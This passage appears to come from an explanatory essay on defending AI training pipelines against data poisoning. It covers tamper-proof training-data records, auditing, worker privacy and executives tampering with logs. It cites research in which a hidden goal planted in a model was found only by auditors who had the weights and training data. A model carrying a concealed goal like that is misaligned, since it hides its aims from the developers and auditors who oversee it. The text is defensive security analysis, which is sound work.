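In a January 2026 research note that it describes as rough, Forethought compares three levels of security. Under Plan A, a developer prevents anyone from swapping a released model for another, audits its models, and keeps a tamper-proof record of all training data. Plan B omits the record, and Plan C includes only the audits. Forethought suspects, without having inspected them, that the leading companies are at Plan C. News reports contain only a few details about how developers check their contractors, such as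 OpenAI's removal of people who used AI tools.

A complete record of the training data stops an attacker from adding data that nobody can later examine, and it lets the developer filter the data before training and consult it during an audit. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of interest* describes some evidence that such a record is useful. When researchers planted a hidden goal in a model, auditors with access to its weights and training data found it, while a team that could only question the model didn't.

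Forethought expects Plan B to be insufficient in the long run. It thinks developers will more likely than not have adopted Plan A by the time poisoning could be catastrophic, partly because capable AI could do much of the engineering. Plan A wouldn't block the doctor by itself, since her answers would be recorded along with everyone else's, but an auditor could use the record to count how often she answered A.

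### Objections

Cost is the most immediate objection. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that many of their measures create friction that discourages companies from adopting them. They also expect major storage problems from a fuller record that keeps a snapshot of the weights and training data at every step. Recording who wrote each of 300 answers is trivial by comparison. For bought data, the expensive safeguards are those that need more training runs or more expert labour, such as duplicate answers.

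Workers also have reason to object, because a signed record can connect a named doctor to everything she wrote for years, and identity checks leave copies of her documents with companies that may leak them, as the Mercor breach showed. A vendor could give each worker a number and keep the names to itself. The developer could still group answers by author and apply its limits, but it couldn't tell that worker 214 at one vendor is worker 87 at another. Storing the answers apart from the signed log would allow a worker's text to be deleted without breaking the chain of hashes.

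The vendor and the developer both have secrets to protect. A vendor that identifies its best experts risks losing them to the client, and a developer that explains exactly what it screens for reveals this to everyone who handles the project. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into ways for vendors to prove that their data is sound, such as custody records that an outsider can audit. An independent auditor could check both sides' records without showing either side the other's, but both would have to trust the auditor.

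Finally, the people who run the records can also falsify them. An append-only log makes it hard to erase an entry, but an administrator with a valid key can still add a false one. Requiring two people to approve each entry helps against a junior employee, but less against senior leaders, who, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, often have the authority to override security controls. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* therefore recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training process, under which nobody, including executives, gets access because of their position. A developer could also send the log's latest hash to an outside body every day. If an executive later rewrote the log's history, it would no longer match the hashes held by that body, and the executive would have to explain why.
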